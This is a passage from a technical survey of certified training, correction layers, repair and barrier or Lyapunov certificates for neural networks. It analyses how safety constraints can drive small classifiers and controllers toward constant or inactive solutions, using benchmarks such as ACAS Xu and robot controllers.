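The dual helps to explain the effect. Let α ≥ 0 be the entry of y that belongs to the condition that the squared inputs add up to at most 1. For an input of any length, the calculation above gives

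f(x) ≤ aᵀy + c₀ + α(‖x‖² − 1),

and for a certified network aᵀy + c₀ is at most zero. At the centre, f(0) ≤ −α. On the outer sphere, ‖x‖² − 1 is 0.69, so the score is at most 0.69α. A score of 1 on the outer sphere therefore requires a score of about −1.45 or lower at the centre. If training holds the centre near zero, a certified network can't be confident about the outer class.

The reported settings only partly support the advice to choose a large ρ for larger networks. The best values of ρ were 1.21 for 5 dimensions, 9.9 for 10, 0.90 for 20 and 7.9 for 40.

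### Results for balls

The table shows the most accurate safe network for each dimension. All have two hidden layers, with three times as many neurons per layer as inputs. The recall for the outer class is calculated from the accuracy, assuming the two classes have equal numbers of test points. The last column shows how long α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, took to verify the finished network.

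| Dimensions | Recall, inner class | Accuracy | Recall, outer class | Training (s) | SDP proof (s) | α,β-CROWN (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.918 | 0.84 | 35 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.953 | 0.91 | 19 | 0.6 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.934 | 0.87 | 22 | 3 | 106 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.930 | 0.86 | 22 | 2.4 | 508 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.969 | 0.94 | 48 | 2.4 | 7,484 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 0.914 | 0.83 | 64 | 13 | timed out |
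| 20 | 1.0 | 0.930 | 0.86 | 206 | 10.4 | timed out |
| 40 | 1.0 | 0.918 | 0.84 | 1,209 | 163 | timed out |

None of these networks has collapsed to a constant output, which would give an accuracy of 0.5 and an outer recall of zero. Accuracy doesn't trend downward as the dimension increases. The networks still misclassify between about 6% and 17% of the outer points. The spheres are perfectly separable, so the safety property doesn't require these errors. They come from the limits of the networks, the proof or the optimiser.

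### Results for boxes

Soletskyi and Dalrymple repeated the experiment with two boxes in place of the spheres. The inner class lies on the surface of a box extending from −1 to 1 along each axis, and the outer class on one extending from −1.3 to 1.3. Accuracy was 0.986 in two dimensions, 0.881 in three, 0.825 in four and 0.617 in five. An accuracy of 0.617 means that the network recognised only about 23% of the outer class, so it was approaching a constant classifier. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the semidefinite bound is too loose on boxes to guide training.

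The dual supports this suspicion. A box has a separate condition for each coordinate, so a certified network satisfies

f(x) ≤ α₁(x₁² − 1) + … + α_d(x_d² − 1), with every αᵢ ≥ 0.

A point on the outer box needs only one coordinate at ±1.3, and the others may be small. If the points cover the surface evenly, the average of xᵢ² is 1.69(d + 2)/(3d), which is 1.13 in two dimensions, 0.94 in three and 0.79 in five. This average is below 1 in three or more dimensions, so the average score on the outer class can't be positive, however long training runs. On the outer sphere, the corresponding limit is 0.69α at every point.

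A perfect classifier can satisfy the safety property itself. One such network sums ReLU(xᵢ − 1) and ReLU(−xᵢ − 1) over all the coordinates and subtracts 0.15. Every neuron is zero on the inner box, so the score there is −0.15, while on the outer box it is at least 0.15. This network fits within the architecture, and even interval bounds certify it, because they show that no neuron can become active on the inner box. The semidefinite bound as published can't certify it, but adding the interval limits of each neuron to the semidefinite problem would solve this particular difficulty.

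The same inequality casts doubt on the reported accuracy of 98.6% in two dimensions. It forces the score to be zero or negative on more than a quarter of the outer square's edge, whatever the values of α₁ and α₂, so accuracy can't exceed about 86% if the data cover the edge evenly. Extra conditions in the code or an uneven sample of points could explain the difference. A missing final proof could also explain it, since Soletskyi and Dalrymple list neither recall nor proof times for the boxes.

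### Would a guarantee for both classes force a zero output?

Soletskyi and Dalrymple give a guarantee only for the inner class because, they argue, a convex bound on the outer sphere also covers the ball inside it. Requiring scores of at least zero on the outer sphere would then require the same of the inner ball, "forcing the classifier to output zero everywhere".

By itself, this argument shows only that the score must be zero on the inner ball if it is at most zero there and at least zero on the larger ball. The score can still be positive outside the inner ball. A two-dimensional example is the sum of ReLU(uₖ · x − 1) over five unit vectors u₁, …, u₅ spaced evenly around a circle. This sum is exactly zero on the inner disc and at least 0.09 everywhere on the outer circle. If a score of zero counts as "inner", this network classifies every point correctly.

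The conclusion is right, however, for their semidefinite bound. A certified network satisfies f(x) ≤ α(‖x‖² − 1). The second requirement implies f(0) ≥ 0, which is possible only if α = 0. The score is then at most zero everywhere. It is also at least zero on the larger ball, so it is zero throughout that ball. This bound therefore can't certify the five-neuron network, even though that network is safe.

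Neither argument can give a guarantee that excludes ties. Such a guarantee would require scores above zero on the outer sphere, and the convex bound would then require them on the inner ball too, where scores must be at most zero. One could cover the outer sphere with convex pieces that avoid the inner ball, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension.

### How far the two-spheres result reaches

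This is a clear case of constrained training producing certified and useful networks, but the task was easy. The data are synthetic, the networks have only two hidden layers, and the largest has about 20,000 parameters. An automated search tuned five settings, and the table lists only the best run for each network size. Soletskyi and Dalrymple don't report how many runs failed or produced a nearly constant network, so the results don't show how reliably the method avoids collapse.

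All eight accuracy figures are multiples of 1/256, rounded to three decimal places, which suggests a test on 256 points. If so, chance could move each figure by one or two percentage points, and the differences between dimensions mean little.

No experiment compares the constraint with a fixed penalty using the same bound, or tests the same constraint with a looser bound. The success could therefore come mostly from the tight bound, and little from the constraint. The results for boxes suggest this, because the method was the same and only the region and its bound changed.

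Soletskyi and Dalrymple called for tighter bounds that can still be computed quickly enough for training, and planned to apply the method to controllers. They don't appear to have published a follow-up, but other researchers have improved the bounds. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) gives conditions under which a semidefinite bound is exact.

Chiu and colleagues add a semidefinite correction with one extra parameter per layer to a fast linear method. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, using balls around images as the regions, they certified 63.5% of the images in 73 seconds each, compared with 2.5% without the correction. They only verify trained networks, but the correction has an explicit formula, so it could probably be used in training too. It is designed for balls and doesn't address the problem with boxes. For full semidefinite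 bounds, *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) still describes computation time on large networks as the bottleneck.

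## Safety built into the network or repaired afterwards

Penalties and multipliers both rely on training to reduce the safety loss, and that loss pulls the network towards constant outputs. Other methods take safety out of the loss. Some build the network so that it can't violate the safety property, which leaves accuracy as the only training goal. Others start from an accurate network and change it as little as possible until the property holds.

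### Reordering the scores

The correction layer of Leino and colleagues sits after the last layer of a trained network. It handles properties that compare scores with one another, which covers every ACAS Xu property except property 1. For each input, the layer takes these steps:

1. Collect the properties whose regions contain the input. If the scores satisfy them all, return the scores unchanged.
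2. Otherwise, list the combinations of comparisons that would satisfy the properties, starting with those that let the network's top answer stay on top.
3. Treat each comparison as an arrow from the higher score to the lower one, and take the first combination whose arrows contain no cycle.
4. Sort the answers into an order that agrees with the arrows, and hand out the original scores in that order.

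Leino and colleagues assume that the network recommends the advisory with the highest score. Under that assumption, property 2 forbids clear of conflict from having the lowest score. Suppose a network gives clear of conflict 100 and the other advisories 900, 300, 140 and 500. The layer can change these scores to 300 for clear of conflict and 900, 140, 100 and 500 for the others. The property then holds, and the advice is unchanged because the same advisory still has the highest score.

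This works for any weights, because the weights only determine which five numbers reach the layer. Comparisons without a cycle always agree with some order of the answers, and the layer can put any five different numbers into that order. If every combination contains a cycle, the layer abstains.

The corrected network is also right wherever the original was, provided the properties never conflict with the correct answer. The table compares the layer with ART, using the figures Lin and colleagues report for ART training with splitting.

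| Benchmark | Method | Certified | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 36 unsafe networks | ART | 36 of 36 | 96.10 |
| ACAS Xu, 36 unsafe networks | Correction layer | 36 of 36 | 100.0 |
| ACAS Xu, 9 safe networks | ART | 9 of 9 | 96.25 |
| ACAS Xu, 9 safe networks | Correction layer | 9 of 9 | 100.0 |
| Collision Detection, 500 properties | ART | 481 | 96.83 |
| Collision Detection, 500 properties | Correction layer | 500 | 99.9 |

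Leino and colleagues give lower accuracies for ART on ACAS Xu, 94.4% and 94.3%, and conclude that ART lowers accuracy by nearly six percentage points. Those figures match the ART runs without splitting, which didn't certify every network. With splitting, the drop is about four points.

The layer's 100.0% score comes from a weak test. The labels come from the original networks, and no test point required the layer to change the top answer, so it left every answer in the test set unchanged.

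### What a correction layer can hide

Because the guarantee holds for any weights, an untrained network with this layer would also satisfy all 500 collision properties. In effect, the layer checks whether the input lies in one of 500 small boxes around data points and, if so, makes sure the output is the stored answer. Therefore only the accuracy, not the score of 500 out of 500, gives information about the underlying network.

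A network that always advises "clear of conflict" would become provably safe in the same way. Outside the properties' regions, it would still always give that advice. Inside the region of property 3, the layer would have to replace that advice with one of the four turns. If the base network ranks the turns poorly, the aircraft may turn the wrong way without violating the property.

Leino and colleagues tested the layer on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes form twenty groups of five. The rule requires the five highest scores to come from the same group as the top answer. The original network broke this rule on about 98% of inputs. The layer removed every violation without changing any top answer, so it can't satisfy the rule by making its condition false. Instead, it gives high scores to classes that the network had ranked low. Leino and colleagues have in mind a system that averages these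 scores over several images, and such a system would count the raised scores as evidence for those classes.

One could detect a poor base network by measuring its accuracy before correction and how often the layer changes the top answer inside each region. The layer adds only 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds per input, and this time hardly depends on the size of the network.

### Blending constrained sub-networks

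Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, build the property into the network's structure before training. For Report/Ignore, two sub-networks are enough. One is unconstrained. The other computes two numbers, a and b, and outputs Ignore = a and Report = a + eᵇ, so Report is always ahead. The final output is

ς · unconstrained output + (1 − ς) · constrained output,

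where ς depends on the input's distance d from the property's region:

ς = 1 − exp(−(d/σ₁)^σ₂).

Inside the region, d and ς are both zero, so only the constrained sub-network contributes to the output and the property holds whatever the weights are. Far from the region, ς is close to 1 and the output comes mostly from the unconstrained sub-network. Training adjusts σ₁ and σ₂ along with the weights, using only the accuracy loss.

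Just outside the region, the constrained sub-network still strongly influences the output. With σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2, ς is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5. For the network to ignore a harmless object there, the unconstrained sub-network must score Ignore above Report by at least 3.5 times the margin by which the constrained sub-network scores Report above Ignore. It can learn to do this because nothing limits its scores.

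With several properties, each combination of overlapping regions gets its own sub-network, so c properties may need up to 2ᶜ sub-networks. At any input, a sub-network that doesn't satisfy an applicable property has a weight of zero. The remaining outputs all lie in the allowed set, so their weighted average does too if the set is convex.

For many properties, the set of allowed outputs isn't convex. Suppose there are three advisories and the first must not have the highest score. The outputs (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3) are both allowed, but their average is (2, 1.5, 1.5), in which the first advisory has the highest score. Requiring the second advisory to score higher than the first would make the set convex, but would also exclude the allowed output (2, 0, 3).

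Mell and colleagues face this problem with VerticalCAS, a simplified system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. The safety rule forbids an advisory if following it could lead to a state from which no later advisory would prevent a near collision. They use a conservative convex version of this rule and train a separate network for each of two previous advisories.

| Previous advisory | Network | Accuracy (%) | Inputs with forbidden advice (%) |
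|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Standard | 96.87 | 0.22 |
| Clear of conflict | Safe predictor | 96.69 | 0.00 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Standard | 93.89 | 0.20 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Safe predictor | 94.78 | 0.00 |

The rule barely reduces accuracy here. In the second case accuracy rises by 0.89 percentage points, which is more than correcting 0.20% of the inputs could achieve, so the rest of the increase must come from differences in architecture or training. The zeros in the last column would appear even before training, so again only the accuracy column is evidence that the networks learned anything.

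### Clipping to a box

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) builds in only part of the guarantee and leaves the rest to training. It splits the network into a backbone of any size and a head, the last linear layer. The backbone computes a list of numbers called an embedding. Two small auxiliary models compute a lower and an upper limit for each number, and a clipping step moves any number outside its limits to the nearer one. The head's input therefore always lies inside a known box.

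To prove a property, a solver searches for an input in the region and a point in its box that together make the head produce a forbidden output. The search leaves out the backbone. If the solver finds no such pair, the property holds for every setting of the backbone's weights, because clipping keeps the embedding inside the box. The property doesn't hold for every setting of the head or the auxiliary models, so training still has to find suitable ones.

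After each ordinary gradient step on the accuracy loss, the solver looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the method makes the smallest change to the head's weights that removes the stored counterexamples:

minimise ‖new head − old head‖², subject to the head's output being allowed at every stored counterexample.

After ordinary training, the method alternates between search and correction until no counterexamples remain or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The method can fail at this stage, but every network in the study passed.

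On nine synthetic regression tasks with six properties each, the average R² was between 0.81 and 0.82. R² compares a network's error with that of always predicting the mean, so a constant network scores about 0. The networks as a group had clearly not collapsed, although individual ones may have. For comparison, Francobaldi and Lombardi trained ordinary networks on labels they had corrected to satisfy the property. In the worst cases, these networks broke the property on more than half of the test inputs.

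Their classification results are harder to interpret. The networks attach several labels to each item, and the property forbids certain pairs of labels. A network that never predicts any label satisfies this property, and if each label applies to 5% of the items, its average accuracy per label is 95%. The scores should therefore be compared with this baseline.

### When the box leaves little room

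Proving that a property holds at every point in a box can require a much larger change to the network than making the property hold. The Report/Ignore network is an example if we treat its first layer as the backbone and the interval bounds on q₁ and q₂ as the box. In the original network, Report's lead is 0.5q₁ − 2q₂. The table shows the smallest change to the last layer's four weights that achieves each goal.

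| Last layer | Report's lead | Distance from original weights | Share of all inputs ignored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5q₁ − 2q₂ | 0 | 46 |
| Safe at every real input in the region | 1.2q₁ − 1.4q₂ | 0.65 | 35 |
| Safe at every point in the box | 0.61q₁ − 0.034q₂ | 1.39 | 12 |
| Never ignores anything | 0.5q₁ | 1.41 | 0 |

The change that makes the whole box safe is almost as large as the change that makes the car never ignore anything. Most of it serves to exclude combinations of q₁ and q₂ that no object can produce. (Both safe versions allow a tie at one corner, which a small margin would prevent.)

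*SMILE* (Francobaldi, 2026), a thesis that develops the method further, reports a more extreme form of this effect for properties that compare two inputs, such as robustness or fairness. Correcting the head alone made it "collapse into an almost constant function". For example, suppose the embedding is a single number, every input has the box [0, 10], and the outputs for two similar inputs may differ by at most 0.5. The solver can assign 0 to one input and 10 to the other, however similar their real embeddings are. This limits the head's weight to at most 0.05, so the output can't vary by more than 0.5 over the whole input space.

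Ordinary training makes this worse, because wide boxes let the backbone work without clipping. In Francobaldi's tests, the boxes grew during training unless the loss included a penalty on their size. For properties of a single input, about 15% of the counterexamples found without such a penalty were false, meaning the real network behaved correctly there. With the two most effective penalties, fewer than 2% were false, and validation loss hardly changed.

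For properties that compare two inputs, Francobaldi also adjusts the auxiliary models, so that training can narrow the boxes instead of flattening the head. The exact version of this correction took too much computation, so he replaced it with a gradient method and a multiplier that grows while a violation remains. A final search for counterexamples still determines whether the guarantee holds.

### Layers that project the output

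Clipping can also stop a network from learning. If an entry of the embedding is 12 and its upper limit is 10, the head receives 10 even after a small change to the backbone, so the gradient for that entry is zero. If the lower limit rises above the upper one, the head receives the lower limit whatever the backbone computes. Francobaldi found that such reversed limits could make training fail completely. He addresses this with a first phase of training that fits the backbone and both auxiliary models to the labels and penalises reversed limits.

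Hard-constraint layers project a forbidden output onto the nearest allowed one, both during training and in use. Francobaldi lists two such methods from 2025, HardNet for safety properties and ENFORCE for any property that concerns one input at a time. Both guarantee the property by construction. He says the main challenge is designing a projection that is differentiable and fast enough.

A differentiable projection can still produce a zero gradient. At v = 4 and θ = 1, the original Report/Ignore network gives Report 1.5 and Ignore 5.25. The projection moves these to the nearest scores that don't put Ignore ahead, which is a tie at 3.375. As long as the projection is active, both projected scores equal the average of the original two, so their difference stays zero however the original scores change. Cross-entropy depends only on that difference, so its gradient is zero and the network learns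 nothing from this example, even if the label is Report. Adding a margin doesn't help, because the projected difference then stays fixed at the margin.

A reordering layer can do worse, teaching the base network the wrong answer while the final output stays correct. It would swap the two scores, giving Report 5.25 and Ignore 1.5. Gradient descent would then raise the base network's score for Ignore, because the layer assigns that score to Report, the correct answer. This may help explain why Leino and colleagues saw no clear advantage in training with their layer instead of adding it afterwards. An accuracy loss on the uncorrected scores would avoid both problems wherever labels exist.

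Repairing outputs afterwards can also be slow. Francobaldi and Lombardi tested a method that trains an ordinary network and projects its outputs only when the network is used. For the forbidden pairs of labels, each projection is an NP-hard problem, and prediction became up to 2¹³ (about 8,000) times slower. Their own networks took only about twice as long as ordinary ones to make predictions, because the property had been dealt with during training.

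### Repairing a trained network

Repair begins with a network that already does its task well. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* formulates the problem as

minimise J(θ), subject to s(f(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the region,

where θ now stands for all the network's weights and s is negative exactly when the output breaks the property. J measures how well the network keeps its original function. It can be the training loss or the distance between the new weights and the old ones.

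When J is this distance, it protects against collapse as long as a useful safe network is closer than a constant one. In the Report/Ignore example, the smallest repair that is safe at every real input moves the last layer by 0.65, while a network that never ignores anything is 1.41 away. The protection is weaker if the last layer's weights start out small, because setting them to zero is then a small change.

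SpecRepair, a tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, continues training from the existing weights without measuring distance. It uses the original training loss plus adjustable penalties on counterexamples. To find counterexamples, it combines all the properties into a single number for each input. An "or" takes the largest of its parts and an "and" takes the smallest, so the number is negative exactly when some property fails. A global search then looks for the input with the lowest number.

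SpecRepair was compared with the logic-based loss DL2 and two other tools, nRepair and minimal modification, on 36 ACAS Xu repair problems. nRepair leaves the original network in place and sends violating inputs to a modified copy. Minimal modification uses a verifier to search for the smallest change to the weights.

| Tool | Repaired | Median accuracy (%) | Median change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
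| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6 | 1,996 |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4 | 6.03 |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | – |

The tool that applies the distance criterion most literally repaired nothing within the three-hour limit. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues add that a small change to the weights can still harm accuracy if the method ignores the training data. SpecRepair's results suggest that the original loss and a good starting point are usually enough without an explicit limit on distance.

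Image classifiers were harder to repair without side effects. Making an MNIST network robust around a single image reduced its accuracy from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%, and repairing it for ten images together reduced it to 93.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 58.6% to a median of 69.6% after repair, presumably because the original network was undertrained and benefited from the extra training. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the repaired network stayed close to the original.

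### Damage next to the repaired region

A repair that changes shared weights also changes the outputs just outside the region. In the Report/Ignore example, the original network wrongly ignores objects in 55% of the region, and the smallest repair corrects all these errors. But it also makes the car report objects that it used to ignore correctly, in an area equal to 2.5% of the input space. This area lies entirely at angles just above or below those in the region. Objects at negative angles get the same answers as before.

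Some spillover is unavoidable in a continuous network. If Ignore's lead has to fall by 3.75 at the edge of the region, and the correction can change by at most 5 per unit of distance, the correction extends at least 0.75 beyond the edge. A correction layer avoids this by switching abruptly at the boundary, but a tiny change in the input there can then change the advice.

A uniformly sampled test set would barely show this kind of damage on ACAS Xu. A better test would compare the repaired and original networks on points sampled from a thin band around each region.

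### When repair stops

Each round of counterexample-guided repair minimises the objective J subject to constraints from the counterexamples found so far, then uses a verifier to search for another one. If the verifier finds none and each minimisation was exact, the repair is the best possible, because the full problem has more constraints and so can't have a lower minimum.

The repair process may never end. Suppose a single weight w must be at least x for every x from 0 to 1, and that J = w². Starting from w = 0, a verifier might return x = 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. Each repair raises w just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so w approaches 1 without reaching it. A verifier that returns the worst violation gives x = 1 first, so one repair is enough.

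Boetius, Leue and Sutter prove that repair with the worst counterexample always terminates for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons. They also prove that repair can run forever for ReLU networks when the input region is unbounded, or when the verifier may return any counterexample. It remains open whether repair with the worst counterexample always terminates for ReLU networks with bounded input regions, a case that includes the ACAS Xu properties and local robustness.

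The theoretical weakness of arbitrary counterexamples caused no problems in the experiments. On ACAS Xu and an MNIST network, repair was consistently faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample than when it searched for the worst one. Using the worst counterexamples often reduced the number of rounds, but finding them usually took more time than this saved.

The repair loop can also end with a useless constant network, so Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, add a condition on performance. Their method computes all the unsafe parts of the input region exactly and adds examples from them to the training data. It stops only when the network is verified safe and its performance is above a threshold set relative to the original network. They report repairing a collision avoidance network and a rocket-landing controller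 with negligible loss of performance. Like ART's accuracy limit, the threshold excludes a collapsed network only if no safe constant network can meet it.

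## Policies that stay safe by doing nothing

A controller acts repeatedly, and each action affects its next input. For example, a network that steers a robot receives the robot's position, and its output affects where the robot moves next. Requirements for a controller therefore apply to whole sequences of states, and a controller can satisfy some of them without ever performing its task.

### Safety and liveness

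Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, set two requirements for a robot that moves through the states x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on:

- Safety: for every t, x(t) lies outside all obstacles.
- Liveness: for some t between 1 and T, x(t) lies in the goal region.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that a particular thing eventually happens. Without the deadline T, no finite observation could show that a robot had failed the liveness requirement, because it might still reach the goal later.

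Suppose a robot's control signal u is the distance it moves in one step, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u. If the network outputs u = 0 for every input, the robot never moves. It stays safe from any starting point outside the obstacles, but it never reaches the goal unless it starts there. The zero action is safe at every position outside the obstacles, so the intersection condition for constants holds.

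Inaction isn't always safe. Sun and Shoukry's simulated robot drives at a constant speed, and the network controls only how fast it turns. If the network outputs zero, the robot drives straight until it hits something. Any other constant output makes it drive in a circle, and with enough room it can circle forever without hitting an obstacle or reaching the goal.

### Guaranteed safety, trained liveness

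Sun and Shoukry guarantee safety with these steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells and the possible controllers into groups. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions, so a group is a range of coefficients for these linear pieces.
2. For each cell and group, compute a set that contains every state the robot could reach in one step.
3. Mark the obstacles as unsafe. Then keep marking cells from which every group of controllers might lead to an unsafe cell, until there are no more to mark.
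4. Train a small network for each remaining cell, and adjust its last layer so that all its linear pieces fall into a safe group.

Step 4 adjusts the policy by projection, using a linear program that keeps the change in the output small. Like the correction layer of Leino and colleagues, this adjustment guarantees safety whatever the weights were before. The guarantee covers only starting points in the unmarked cells. If the sets in step 2 were loose enough, step 3 would mark every cell, and the guarantee would still be correct but would not cover any starting points.

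A projection can't guarantee liveness the way it guarantees safety. The method proves that every controller in a group keeps every state in the cell away from unsafe cells, but only that some controllers in the group move some states in the cell closer to the goal. It picks the safe group with the largest volume of such states, then trains the network on expert examples or with rewards.

Liveness therefore needs a separate check after training. For each cell, the check computes all the states that the robot can reach in one step under the trained network. If these always lie in cells closer to the goal, the robot can't circle forever and must reach the goal. If the check fails for one cell, only that cell's network needs more training.

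All the simulated trajectories that Sun and Shoukry plotted reached the goal without a collision, but they are only a sample. The method also needs much more computation as the number of state variables grows. Going from two to ten variables increased the number of cells from 69 to 17,664 and the time to construct the graph of possible moves from 0.7 seconds to 2.7 hours.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

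Another approach trains a second network, called a certificate, which turns a condition on the system's immediate motion into a proof about its whole future. One kind of certificate is a barrier function h, which assigns a number to every state. The certified set contains the states where h is at least zero. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, require that this set contain no forbidden state and that, at every permitted state, some available control action satisfy

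rate of change of h ≥ −γh, where γ > 0.

If the controller always chooses such an action, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−γt), so a system that starts with positive h keeps it positive and never leaves the certified set.

A controller can satisfy a barrier function's safety condition without doing anything useful. While a robot stands still, the rate of change of the barrier function h is zero, so the condition holds wherever h is at least zero.

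A Lyapunov function V proves that a system converges to a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path, much as energy does in a pendulum with friction. If the system stopped anywhere but the target, V would stop decreasing, so a Lyapunov function does prove liveness. The proof usually covers only the states where V is below a threshold ρ. This set lies inside the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system converges. A controller can't pass this test by doing nothing, but the certified set can be so small that the proof is useless.

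### Certificates that are constant

A badly written loss can be lowest when the certificate is zero everywhere. Wang and colleagues' loss has two parts. Over permitted states, it averages the absolute value of the smaller of

d(x) − h(x) and (highest achievable rate of change of h) + γh(x) − m,

where d(x) is the distance to the nearest forbidden state and m is a margin. Over forbidden states, it averages max(h(x) + m, 0).

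Suppose m = 0 and h is zero everywhere. The smaller of the two expressions is then zero at every permitted state, and the second part of the loss is zero too. The zero function therefore minimises the loss, although its certified set includes all the forbidden states.

With Wang and colleagues' settings, m = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, the zero function has a loss of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, and a constant h of −0.05 has a slightly lower loss of 0.075. The margin thus prevents constants from reaching zero loss, but their loss is still small. The verifier that runs during training rejects both functions, because the zero function isn't strictly negative at forbidden states and the negative constant has a rate of change of zero where the condition requires at least 0.025.

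Wang and colleagues' safety theorem also requires h to have a nonzero slope at the edge of the certified set. They don't check this condition because it fails only if the weights are zero or cancel exactly, which they say almost surely never happens. That is reasonable for random weights, but training can drive weights towards zero when doing so lowers the loss. Their margin and strict verification are therefore important safeguards, though they note that the margin makes the certified set smaller.

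Some methods impose the condition on the rate of change only at the edge of the certified set. *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) does this for ReLU networks. A barrier function h equal to −1 everywhere satisfies the condition vacuously because its certified set is empty and has no edge. To rule this out, the training loss adds a penalty of max(ε − h, 0) at sampled starting states and max(ε + h, 0) at sampled unsafe states. If the two penalties have equal weight, their sum is at least 2ε for any constant h. The sum can be zero only if h is positive at the sampled starting states and negative at the sampled unsafe states.

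*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes a set that encloses all the points where the barrier function is zero, and bounds the function's rate of change there. When the total loss is zero, the certificate is valid without further verification. The loss must also cover the starting and unsafe states, because otherwise a function with no zeros would have zero loss.

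A Lyapunov function can fail in a similar way. The function V = 0 is never negative and never increases, so it satisfies the conditions if the inequalities aren't strict. Strict inequalities exclude it, but the loss can't require a fixed rate of decrease everywhere, because V is constant when the system rests at its target. For a system with velocity −x and its target at zero, V = x² changes at a rate of −2x². If V had to decrease at a rate of at least 0.001, it would fail at every point within about 0.022 of the target, even though the system is stable.

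Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, explains that this vanishing margin makes strict decrease hard to preserve in a neural network, and builds the behaviour at the target into the network's structure. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, instead leave out a small set around the target. Their proof then shows that every path enters this set and stays there, but not that the path converges to the target.

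### Certified sets that shrink to almost nothing

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. They require that if V(x) is below ρ, V must fall by at least a fraction κ in the next step and the next state must stay inside a given box. The network computes V, so it can satisfy this rule by making V at least ρ almost everywhere, since the rule doesn't apply there. V is zero at the target by construction, so the certified set can't be empty, but the rule doesn't stop it from shrinking to a negligible size.

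The loss can push states out of the certified set (the states where V(x) < ρ). Shi and colleagues measure a violation at x by the smaller of ρ − V(x) and the amount by which the condition required inside the set fails. Suppose ρ = 1, and a state has V = 0.9 and fails the condition by 0.3. The violation is ρ − V = 0.1, so gradient descent raises V until the state leaves the set, without improving the controller.

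An extra loss term prevents the collapse. It penalises high values of V only when the share of randomly sampled states in the box with V below ρ is under a chosen minimum. Shi and colleagues call the term necessary because training could otherwise satisfy the rule with a negligibly small set. The term needs no proof of its own, since anyone can measure the set's size after training.

Their main baseline is *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), which trains on counterexamples. The table gives the volume of each certified set. The last column is the volume from Shi and colleagues divided by the volume of their box. "Output" means the controller has to estimate the state from limited measurements.

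| System | Dimensions | Baseline | Shi and colleagues | Share of box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 239.04 | 505.4 | 88 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 187.20 | 457.9 | 79 |
| Pendulum, output | 4 | 6.26 | 12.23 | 52 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 18.27 | 20.79 | 58 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 10.53 | 14.03 | 39 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 54.39 | 1.0 |
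| Quadrotor, output | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.11 |

A separate verifier confirmed all of Shi and colleagues' sets. The last one isn't degenerate, despite its small volume. In eight dimensions, shrinking a box to 0.11% of its volume leaves each side 43% as long. Likewise, the 164-fold increase in volume over the baseline is slightly less than a doubling in each direction.

The baseline's loss also rewards a large certified set, using states chosen with the help of a classical controller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the size term. The larger sets more likely come from training on bounds and splitting difficult regions, which makes the trained networks easier to verify.

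The box limits the certified set, so Li and colleagues enlarge the training region as they find paths that converge from further out. For a cart balancing a pole, their sets have an average volume of 306, compared with 0.93 for Shi and colleagues' method in the same study. Shi and colleagues' box has a volume of only 16, so most of the larger set lies outside it. A formal proof supports the result for the cart. For the quadrotor, Li and colleagues report a set more than 150,000 times as large as before, but the evidence is mainly a search that found no counterexamples. The formal proof shows only that the system never leaves a smaller set.

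Li and colleagues also explain how the choice of training points can make a certified set collapse. Their loss is based on an equation whose solution describes the whole region of attraction:

rate of change of V = −a(1 + V)(1 − V)‖x‖^p, with a > 0.

The constant V = 1 solves the equation exactly, because both sides are zero, and it means that no state converges. The requirement that V be zero at the target rules out this solution, but it constrains V at only one point. Li and colleagues train on points both inside and outside the current set. They warn that training only on outside points could shrink the set back towards the target, while training only on inside points gives no signal to enlarge it.

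The cart's final set fills less than 1% of the training region, so random sampling would almost always choose points outside it. When Li and colleagues tried random sampling on the cart and the quadrotor, no run passed even their weakest test, which only simulates paths from inside the set. The success rates don't distinguish collapsed sets from controllers that failed in some other way.

A loss term that reduces the computation needed for a proof can also favour small certified sets. Zhang and colleagues penalise variation in the pattern of active neurons along the edge of the certified set, because each pattern needs its own check. A constant function has no edge, so it incurs no penalty. They therefore report how much of the safe region each certificate covers. For a spacecraft task, the penalty reduced the number of patterns from 6,371 to 627 while coverage stayed at about 98.6%. For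 one obstacle-avoidance network, it reduced the number from 40 to 13, but coverage fell from 91.9% to about 86%.

### When inaction earns more than trying

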